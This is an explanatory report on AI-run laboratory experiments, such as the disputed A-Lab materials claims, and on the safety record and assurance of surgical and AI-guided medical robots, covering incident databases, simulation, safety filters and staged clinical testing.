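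The most elaborate demonstration stored a message in DNA and read it back. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, the message was "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change." The run reported in *Nature* took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the text without error. The preprint describes an earlier run that took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, while people only replenished reagents. Nakamura notes that people still restock the published system and maintain its machines, and that it works on particular experiments in a laboratory prepared for them.

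AutoDNA also found a cancer-linked mutation in a DNA sample, but clinical tests had already identified it. The stored message was known beforehand too. Such tasks are good tests of accuracy because the results can be checked against known answers, but they do not produce new discoveries.

AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, is narrower in scope. It turns a written request into an instruction file for a single robot, the Big Kahuna, which dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals. One agent talks with the user and passes parts of the task to others, which do the calculations, plan the vial layout and add the processing steps. Another agent then checks the procedure for errors, and a person reviews it before the robot starts.

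Panapitiya and colleagues tested AutoLabs by comparing its procedures for five experiments with correct versions they had written themselves. The experiments ranged from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed reaction across several plates. They tested 20 configurations of the system, ten times each. The choice of language model mattered most. Models trained to work through a problem before answering cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. Models without this training made mistakes such as treating a 1% solution of an ingredient as if it were pure.

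PNNL (2026) reports that AutoLabs translated all five experiments into steps for the robot. But R&D World reports that the physical robot fully executed two of the five, and that the instruction file for the hardest experiment sometimes had problems loading.

Human help had mixed effects on AutoLabs' procedures. When three data scientists and software engineers answered its questions about the experiments, the procedures for the easier experiments were worse than when AutoLabs relied on its own judgement. An expert engineer improved most of the results but overlooked missing stirring commands and an unnecessary delay. Only one expert took part, so this is weak evidence of how often experts in general would miss such errors.

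### Did A-Lab make any new materials?

A glowing protein or a recovered message is a clear sign of success. Success was harder to judge for A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It tried to make inorganic materials that computers had predicted but nobody was known to have produced.

Software proposed a recipe based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An instrument then recorded how the product scattered X-rays. The scattering pattern depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged, so it helps to identify the material. An algorithm compared the pattern with the one expected for the target and decided whether the synthesis had worked. If it had not, the system changed the conditions and tried again.

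In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Human intervention raised the total to 43.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. Some of the computed patterns fitted the measurements very poorly. In other cases, a known compound or mixture of known compounds explained the measurements better. A smaller number of materials were correctly identified, but other researchers had already reported them.

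The most common problem was disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form one crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same kind of position. The prediction software assigned each element its own fixed positions, so it could list an orderly arrangement of the same atoms as an undiscovered material. The orderly version would be new if someone made it, but if the two elements scatter X-rays similarly, its X-ray pattern may be impossible to tell apart from the disordered crystal's. Leeman and colleagues think that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials.

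A-Lab's definition of "new" did not rule out this mistake. The team chose targets that the Materials Project database listed as theoretical and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the other database omits many, so a known disordered material could be missing from both.

Leeman and colleagues also argue that a good match between the measured pattern and the target's is not enough to show that the target was made, because many structures can produce nearly the same pattern. They say a chemist who claims to have made a new material should also try to explain the data with known compounds and the unreacted ingredients, and should usually measure which elements the product contains.

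The critics have the stronger case on whether A-Lab showed that it had made new materials. Where X-rays cannot distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, the data do not rule out the ordered one. But whoever claims a discovery has to prove it, and a known material is the simpler explanation.

Leeman and colleagues call it impressive that machines completed the whole cycle of making and measuring materials without human intervention. Their objection is to the interpretation of the measurements, which mattered more because the system used it to decide what to do next. When the algorithm misclassified a synthesis as successful, the system did not try again, and the error counted towards the 71% success rate. More experiments would not have corrected this, since the same algorithm would have interpreted those results too. In the protein study, by contrast, every plate carried samples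 of purified protein in known amounts, so the measurements had a reference that did not depend on GPT-5.

People share the blame because they defined "new", wrote the paper and reviewed it for *Nature*. Automation made the problem larger by producing dozens of claims in less than three weeks, and each claim took a specialist time to check.

### Choosing what to find out

Some machines have proposed hypotheses as well as recipes. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces this work to Adam, a "robot scientist" whose discoveries its developers reported in 2009. Adam generated hypotheses about the functions of genes in yeast metabolism and tested them with its own equipment. Manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions, an independent check that A-Lab's results lacked. Its successor, Eve, used machine learning to choose which compounds to test as drugs, and identified an anticancer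 compound that might also work against malaria.

The yeast work continued with Genesis, a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that grows yeast in very small vessels under controlled conditions. *Genesis-DB* (2023) describes its database, which stores knowledge about yeast in a form that software can reason with. In one example, the developers used the database to model how yeast genes are switched on and off and to guide the next hypotheses and experiments.

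Language models can draw hypotheses from a much wider literature. *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (Moran, 2026) reports on two *Nature* papers about systems that generate hypotheses, help design experiments and refine the hypotheses in light of the data. But people still usually set the problem. In the Virtual Lab, described in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, a human researcher poses the question and AI agents plan how to answer it.

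The protein study shows why setting the problem matters. The researchers behind the earlier record had cut reagent costs so far that lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the total. Smith and colleagues therefore chose total cost per gram as their goal. If they had told GPT-5 to keep lowering the reagent bill, it could have run thousands of experiments to reduce a bill that made up less than a tenth of the total cost. Smith and colleagues say they aim to extend what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", research that solves problems within an accepted framework.

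Software could perhaps learn to choose goals too, but it would have much less feedback to learn from. Testing a plate of proteins produces results within about a day, whereas it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and no instrument measures that.

Even predicting which experiments will turn out well is difficult. In the first three rounds of the protein study, a second language model, told to act as a laboratory head, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two later rounds without any scoring. Smith and colleagues could not show that higher scores predicted better experiments. They did not report having human scientists score the same designs, so people might have done no better.

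## What has gone wrong with surgical robots and AI-guided devices?

Almost every recorded accident with a surgical robot happened while a surgeon was controlling it. These accidents are still relevant to autonomous robots, which would use much of the same hardware. SRT-H, for example, ran on a research version of the da Vinci, the robot that most accident studies examine.

### How the US database works

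The FDA keeps a public database of device reports called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). As *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains, each report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, while health professionals and patients may choose to.

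MAUDE does not record how many operations took place, so a large number of reports may mean that a robot is dangerous or just that surgeons use it a lot. To get a rate, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, took the number of operations from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations. They calculated that malfunctions occurred in 0.46% of operations. Hospitals that had published their own records averaged 3%, which suggests that most malfunctions are never reported to MAUDE.

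Reporting habits also change. Between 2006 and 2013, the number of reports per year rose about 32-fold, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Robots may have become less reliable, but the manufacturer also changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and concerns about robotic surgery from the FDA and the press in early 2013 probably prompted more people to file reports.

### Reports from 2000 to 2013

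Alemzadeh and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records with language-processing software and reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about robots used in keyhole surgery. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. The reports included 144 classed as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions. These labels are not fully reliable, since 160 reports filed as malfunctions or as "other" also described an injury. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports.

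The table lists the kinds of technical failure. Some reports appear in more than one row. A conversion is an operation that the team finished without the robot.

| Failure | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electric sparks from instruments, or damaged insulating covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
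| Instruments moved without a command, or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| The system detected a fault and stopped | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

Most of the deaths had no reported link to a technical failure. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the people who filed the reports attributed 43 to the ordinary risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's earlier health and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports gave little or no information about the cause.

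Injuries followed a different pattern, with 62% of 410 reports involving a malfunction and only 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. Manufacturers have to report a burnt instrument, but a surgeon's mistake with a robot that worked properly is less likely to end up in a database about devices. The figures therefore don't show that machines injure patients nine times as often as surgeons do.

Reported deaths also varied by type of operation. There were 52 per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, even though the robot was usually the same. Alemzadeh and colleagues think the rate may be higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery because the operations are harder and the surgeons have less experience with robots.

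### Newer counts

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls the 2000–2013 figures the most comprehensive available, but *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers about nine times as many operations. It found 66,651 MAUDE reports on da Vinci robots between January 2015 and June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations.

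The da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the standard X and Xi models and six times the reported death rate. The SP may be more dangerous, but its surgeons may also have had less practice, taken on more difficult cases, or reported problems more diligently. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow operations from the start, which could distinguish between these explanations.

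Even the total number of reports differs between studies. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Analysis of Technical Risks and Ethical Lapses*, gathered 59,098 da Vinci reports for 2005 to 2024. That is fewer than Hsieh and Huang's total, although the period is nearly twice as long.

MAUDE appears to miss nearly all abandoned operations. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, summarises a conference talk on the manufacturer's data for all 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide with the X and Xi in 2022. Surgical teams abandoned 0.07% of them, or about 70 per 100,000. Hsieh and Huang's figure from MAUDE is 2.1 per 100,000. The years and models differ, and the definitions may too, but the gap is more than thirtyfold.

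The best estimate of harm caused by breakdowns comes from *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025), which pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The robot or its instruments malfunctioned in 1.0% of operations, and the malfunction injured the patient in about one operation in 10,000. This is a good record for the hardware, but the estimate excludes injuries caused by a surgeon's decisions while the robot was working normally.

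Problems with robots that operate on bone are less well documented. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found 140 reports about joint-replacement robots in the Australian regulator's database between July 2012 and December 2025. None of them concerned the TSolution One, which mills bone by itself.

### A navigation device before and after AI

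AI is also used in surgical devices that are not robots. Reuters investigated some of them in a February 2026 article, which Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The article's main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The surgeon holds the instruments and makes every movement.

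TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. By then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

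Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between any injury and the device or its AI.

The increase is large enough to need an explanation, but the reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about the same incident. Reuters gives no count of TruDi operations before and after the change. If many more surgeons began using TruDi after 2021, reports would have risen anyway.

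It is also unclear whether the AI could have caused the alleged errors. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Locating the instruments is a separate task that any navigation system must do, with or without AI. Finding out would require the device's logs from the operations where errors were alleged and the missing count of operations.

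Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Only 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. Most of the failures may have had nothing to do with AI, or the people filing the reports may not have been able to tell. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into 27 broad categories, but one category covers all software problems, from ordinary programming bugs to errors by an AI model, so the categories don't help much in identifying failures caused by AI.

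A review can confirm fewer failures than were reported. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 itself and concluded that its device had missed one, but it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

Recalls are stronger evidence than reports because a recall normally follows an identified problem with the product. According to Reuters, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

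ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has opened its own reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). This may lead to better reports, but voluntary reports will still not show how often a device worked properly.

### When the camera image changes

The learned policies that have clipped, cut and sewn in experiments are not in clinical use, so their known failures come from laboratories. Many of these failures happen just because the camera has moved. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026) compares a new policy with ACT, the small model from the suturing benchmark. Both succeeded in 95% of attempts with the camera in its calibrated position. When the camera was shifted by up to 3 cm, the new policy succeeded in 65% of attempts and ACT in 35%. When it was rotated by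 up to 10 degrees, the new policy succeeded in 40% and ACT in 15%.

The new policy works by tracking five points in the image. When the researchers hid two of them, its success rate fell to 30%, and with four hidden it fell to zero. Blood, smoke or another instrument could hide such points in a real operation.

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, where robots followed a surgeon's thread, varying the background also cut a large pretrained model's success rate from 75% to 50%. Policies trained from scratch coped less well with varied backgrounds. Without the side camera, every policy misjudged depth far more often, in 40% to 65% of attempts.

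Developers could miss these weaknesses if they tested only on recorded images. *FlowScope* (2026) altered 400 recorded images in 12 ways, including changes to brightness, colour and sharpness. The policies' average error rose by no more than 0.30 mm, and the increase did not match how well each policy did on the real robot. On a real robot, each small error changes the next camera image, and the robot can end up in a position that few demonstrations covered. Tests on recorded images miss this because the images stay the same whatever the policy does.

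Deliberate manipulation has a much larger effect. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, ran 620 trials in which robots either removed a piece of foam from artificial tissue or inserted a suturing needle into it. On average, three kinds of policy succeeded in about 72% of attempts with unaltered images and about 11% with manipulated ones. Random noise had little effect. Nine students who watched recordings took two to six seconds on average to notice that something was wrong.

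The experiment was close to a worst case because it assumed an intruder with detailed inside knowledge of the policy. However, defences were weak. Training one policy to resist manipulation cut its success rate from 90% to 30% even on unaltered images.

### What greater autonomy would remove, keep and add

The table sorts the failures by cause. The first two columns are based mainly on accidents with existing robots. The last column is partly a forecast, since its evidence comes from experiments.

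| Cause | Autonomy could remove | Autonomy would keep | Autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Little | Broken or sparking instruments, failed electronics | Faults in the extra sensors the robot relies on |
| Perception | A surgeon's lapses of attention | Lost video, blood and smoke | Errors when the view differs from the training data |
| Planning | Some poor decisions by individual surgeons | Plans based on misleading scans | The same wrong decision in every hospital that uses the software |
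| Handover | Little | The switch to ordinary surgery after a breakdown | Cases in which the software fails to recognise that it needs help |
| Training of staff | Clumsy use of the hand and foot controls | Wrong cables, settings or incisions | Supervisors who have had less practice at operating |
| Security | Little | Interference with a remote connection | Manipulated images that directly change the robot's movements |

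Hardware faults become more serious when nobody is there to take over. System errors and video problems accounted for only 7% of the reports in the 2000–2013 study but 59% of the conversions. The da Vinci stops when it detects a fault it cannot correct, which is reasonably safe because a surgeon can finish the operation another way. In Paciotti and colleagues' pooled figures, malfunctions caused conversions in 0.09% of operations. At that rate, a robot with perfect judgement but the same hardware would need somebody to finish about one operation in 1,100.

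Such handovers can already go badly. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The team was not adequately trained for this, and the surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that keeps the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. More autonomy would not have prevented the electronic fault, and a surgeon who had only been watching would have had more to catch up on.

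Software changes can also cause faults in a machine that had been working well. In November 2025 Intuitive Surgical, the da Vinci's manufacturer, began recalling some da Vinci 5 consoles because a new software version could make interface content disappear from a monitor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1428-2026* (2026). Gumbs and colleagues warn that a system that keeps learning after approval may get worse silently. A surgeon would notice missing content on a monitor at once, but a slight loss of accuracy in placing clips would be much harder to spot.

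The main safety argument for autonomy is that it could prevent surgeons' mistakes, but the accident records are least useful for testing this argument. MAUDE contains few reports of mistakes made with a working robot and no count of the mistakes that surgeons caught and corrected. Nobody can use it to work out how many injuries an autonomous robot would prevent, or whether it would prevent more than it caused.

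## How could a fully autonomous system be shown to be safe enough?

Accident records cannot settle whether an autonomous robot is safe enough, so its developers would have to produce evidence of its safety, starting before it treats its first patient. They would identify what could go wrong, argue that each danger is under control, and run enough tests to support the argument.

### Working out what could go wrong

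Makers of medical devices analyse hazards by following ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Throughout the device's life, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed the 2019 edition as current in March 2025.

Greenlight Guru, a company that sells software to device makers, lists the standard's main definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

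In gallbladder removal, the robot has to clip and cut the cystic duct, a side branch of the main bile duct. The main duct carries bile from the liver to the gut and must stay intact. The scissors are a hazard, a hazardous situation arises when they are about to close on the main duct, and the harm is a bile duct injury. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that such injuries are associated with up to a threefold increase in mortality. A manufacturer might control the risk by adding a check before every cut, and would then have to show that the check works.

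Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying how such accidents could happen. Analysts list everything that affects safety, including the people involved. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, work out what could cause them, and write requirements to prevent them.

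For example, SRT-H paused so that people could load clips and change instruments. If the gallbladder shifted slightly during a pause and the robot resumed where it left off, the next clip could land in the wrong place, even though the staff, the clip applier and the software had all worked as intended. The analysts could require the robot to identify both tubes again after every pause.

### A safety case for clipping the cystic duct

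A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It stresses that the argument means little apart from the whole system and its setting. For example, a safety case for clipping pig organs on a rack would not apply to surgery on patients.

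The main claim in a short safety case for patients could be that, when adults have planned gallbladder removal and a surgeon has exposed the two tubes, the robot clips and cuts them without human help and injures the main bile duct in no more than 0.23% of operations. That is the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery in a study described below. The supporting argument is that the robot will meet this target if it satisfies five smaller claims reliably enough.

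| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has correctly identified the cystic duct (weakest link) | Tests on many patients, including those with unusual anatomy | Pig organs that people had dissected first |
| The clips seal both tubes and the cuts fall between clips | Leak tests on living tissue | Eight successes on pig organs |
| The instruments stay away from the main duct | Measured distances during operations on moving tissue | Simulation and laboratory tests with simple shapes as forbidden zones |
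| The robot notices a failure in time to prevent harm | Tests with realistic failures in living tissue | Simulation and tests on synthetic tissue |
| If the robot stops, the patient stays safe until someone or something can finish | Tests of every possible stopping point | Live-animal trials with a surgeon standing by |

The argument is most vulnerable at the first claim because the others depend on it. If the robot mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, even a perfectly placed clip will injure the patient. A system that keeps the instruments out of forbidden zones would protect the wrong duct, and a failure detector might record a normal operation.

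When removing a gallbladder, surgeons try to avoid mistakes by obtaining the "critical view of safety", which means clearing away tissue until only two tubes visibly enter the gallbladder. Burns and colleagues pooled studies covering 6.5 million operations and found no statistically significant link between this step and fewer injuries. The step may still work, because in two of the four studies that examined it, injuries were too rare to reveal a difference. But in another, only 12.4% of operation notes described the view correctly, and in a survey of 446 surgeons, only 21.8% correctly identified its elements. A robot that learned to recognise the view from surgeons' labels could therefore learn from many wrong ones.

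Unusual anatomy makes identification harder. In one study of 1,289 patients, those with abnormal bile ducts had about 17 times the odds of an injury, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3 to 84). A developer would most need to test cases with unusual anatomy. SRT-H's training recordings excluded organs with unusual arteries.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose that a robot has a true failure rate of p and that its operations are independent trials. The chance of n operations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

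upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, an unbroken run of n successes would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For the eight successes of *SRT-H*, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. The robot may be far better than that, but eight trials cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one in three. (The shortcut 3/n gives 38% here and becomes accurate only with larger numbers.)

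Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately doesn't change the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole procedure. It would give 136 successes and an upper bound of about 2.2% per task, but a robot that fails 2.2% of its tasks will fail at least once in a sequence of 17 about 31% of the time. The tasks are also unlikely to be independent, since they involve the same organ.

The best recent figures for human surgeons come from Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. They studied 737,908 older Americans and counted bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair within a year. In the subset used for comparison, the rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after operations with a surgeon-controlled robot. The rate was about three times as high with the robot at every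 level of patient risk, possibly because many surgeons were still learning to use it.

Other sources define injury differently. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a major injury rate of 0.1% in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies, or 0.4% and 0.8% when minor injuries are included. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which the injury rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

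The table applies the formula to several of these rates.

| Human injury rate | Operations it describes | Robot operations needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | Surgeon-controlled robot, all patients | About 415 |
| 0.3% | Emergency keyhole surgery, major injuries | About 1,000 |
| 0.23% | Ordinary keyhole surgery, all patients | About 1,300 |
| 0.15% | Ordinary keyhole surgery, low-risk patients | About 2,000 |
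| 0.1% | Planned keyhole surgery, major injuries | About 3,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement. With one failure, it takes about 1,600 operations rather than 1,000 to show a rate below 0.3%.

The zero-failure test is also very hard to pass. A robot as safe as the average keyhole surgeon, with a true injury rate of 0.23%, would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,300 operations without an injury. To have an 80% chance, it would need an injury rate about one-thirteenth of the surgeon's. Failing the test would not show that a robot was worse than a surgeon.

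A fairer test would randomly assign patients to the robot or a surgeon and compare injury rates. If both had a true rate of 0.23%, a trial would need roughly 5,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend multi-phase trials for machines that can start irreversible actions on their own, but they give the minimum number of procedures only as a placeholder, "X".

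These numbers are valid only if the test operations resemble those the robot will perform in use. A thousand successes on healthy, neatly dissected pig organs would be weak evidence that the robot could operate safely on an inflamed human gallbladder. Burns and colleagues found that acute inflammation raised the odds of injury by about 74%.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of operations without endangering anyone, and it can include anatomy that a hospital's surgeons might see once a year. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests a simulator that generates video of what a surgical robot's camera would show as the robot moves. A second model classifies each video as a success or a failure. The researchers ran each of six versions of robot-control models ten times per task, both in the simulator and on a real research robot. The tasks were picking up a needle, handing it over,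 driving it through and tying a knot.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A faster successor, *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), reached 0.70, which means simulated scores account for about half of the variation in real ones. Such scores could help a developer discard poor designs, but they are far too imprecise to distinguish an injury rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%. The newer simulator was also less accurate in scenes where thin structures interact, which would include a clip closing on a duct.

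Across seven studies that tested the same system in simulation and in reality, Shahid and colleagues found that success rates in reality ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. A million simulated operations would estimate the robot's failure rate in the simulator very precisely, but would not reduce the error caused by simulated tissue behaving differently from real tissue.

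Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures, because developers learn much less when the simulated robot makes no mistakes. If it cuts the wrong duct whenever an artery crosses in front of it, they have a specific problem to investigate on real tissue.

### Safeguards that act during the operation

Some developers add a separate system that limits what a learned policy can do. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, describe a safety filter that checks each movement before the robot makes it. Around a spherical forbidden zone with centre c and radius r, the filter calculates

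b(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

where x is the position of the instrument's tip. The value is positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. The filter then requires that

rate of change of b ≥ −γ × b

so the closer the tip gets to the zone, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge, it may not move inward at all. If the policy's chosen movement breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest movement that doesn't. The number γ sets how cautious the filter is. In one test, raising γ from 5 to 25 cut the average safety margin from 9.9 cm to 4.8 cm, but a value that is too low can stop the robot from doing its job.

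A second rule keeps the robot close to positions that appear in its training demonstrations, because its model of its own movements may be wrong elsewhere. Hu and colleagues prove mathematically that a robot that starts outside the forbidden zone will stay outside. They report almost no violations in simulation and on a research version of the da Vinci. Unfiltered policies entered the forbidden zone in up to 100% of trials on some tasks.

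The proof assumes that the robot's prediction errors never exceed a limit, which the researchers set from the largest errors they measured. The forbidden zones in the tests were fixed spheres and cylinders that people had placed in advance. In a patient, the robot would have to locate the main bile duct and move the zone with it as the patient breathes. If the robot identified the duct correctly, the filter could then keep the instrument away from it very reliably.

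In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for failures that a fixed boundary would miss, such as a dropped needle. They trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show after a given series of movements. The alarm goes off when the actual image differs too much from the prediction.

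The team set the alarm's threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If later successful runs are like those 19, the chance of a false alarm in a new one is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee does not cover missed failures. In tests on four tasks with a camera mounted near the instrument's tip, the alarm detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs and went off in 2.5% of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures.

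The researchers caused most of the failures on purpose. Of the 90 that occurred naturally, the better camera detected 87.8%. If that figure held in surgery, a robot that failed in 1% of operations would have an undetected failure in about 0.12%, which is low enough to be useful. But detecting a failure doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The average delay was about one second, and scissors can close faster than that. Huang and colleagues used synthetic tissue and did not develop a way for the robot to recover after an alarm.

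Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed around regulations in fewer than 3% of the applied studies they reviewed.

### Testing on patients in stages

Surgical researchers have a framework for introducing new procedures gradually, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study). According to *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, drug trials are a poor model for surgery because results depend on the surgeon's skill, developers keep changing the technique, and surgeons and patients often have strong preferences about treatment. An autonomous robot would partly remove the problem of varying skill, since every copy could run the same software, but it would probably make the problem of changing techniques worse, because software is easy to change.

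The table shows how the five stages might apply to a clipping robot. The patient numbers are invented, and the last column assumes no bile duct injuries in the first three stages.

| Stage | What would happen | What the results could show |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 5 patients, with a surgeon approving each clip and cut | Injury rate below 45% |
| Development | 30 patients, while engineers fix problems | Injury rate below 10%, if the fixes are minor |
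| Exploration | 300 patients in several hospitals | Injury rate below 1%, and which patients are unsuitable |
| Assessment | A randomised trial with 5,400 patients in each group | Whether the injury rate is less than double the surgeons' rate |
| Long-term study | A registry of every operation | Rare failures and changes over time |

The early stages limit how many patients face a risk that nobody has yet measured, but they cannot show that the robot is as safe as a surgeon. Dexter, a surgeon-controlled robot, went through the development and exploration stages for gallbladder removal. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* describes pilot operations and staff training, followed by systematic recording of complications and results.

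Autonomous systems have made much less progress. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022 and found that all were at stage 0, before any testing on people. The 2026 review by Shahid and colleagues also found no autonomous operations on people by robots trained by reinforcement learning.

*From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts the IDEAL framework to AI, sets no fixed number of patients for each stage. An algorithm trained on millions of past cases may still have no evidence from live use. The right number depends on how rare the harm is, how much hospitals and patients vary, and how stable the software is.

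Trials with a surgeon standing by measure the safety of the robot and the surgeon together. If the surgeon stops the robot before a bad cut, the patient is unharmed, but the robot would have failed on its own. A trial meant to support full autonomy should count each intervention as a failure unless a review shows that it was unnecessary. Interventions will probably be more common than injuries, so counting them would also reveal problems after fewer operations.

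### After release, and after every update

Some failures are so rare that only widespread use will reveal them. Surgeons in the United States remove about 800,000 gallbladders a year, according to Burns and colleagues. If a robot did 1% of these operations at the average keyhole rate, about 18 patients would suffer a serious duct injury each year. At twice that rate, there would be about 37. A registry that recorded every operation could detect that difference, but slowly, since some patients have repair surgery only months later. Guzman and colleagues recommend mandatory registries, monthly reports and automatic shutdown triggers for the riskiest systems. These triggers would work better if they also responded to early signs such as failed grasps and unexpected stops.

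Monitoring has to continue because the conditions of use change, and the original trials tested the system only under the earlier conditions. Guzman and colleagues warn that an AI system's performance can drift when patient populations or hospital routines change, even if the software stays the same. A new model of endoscope may be enough to cause this, as in the rabbit experiment.

If a software update retrains the policy, the new version may make mistakes that the old one never made. On the strictest view, the count of successful operations then returns to zero. A developer who released four versions a year would need about 5,200 failure-free operations annually to keep showing a failure rate below 0.23%.

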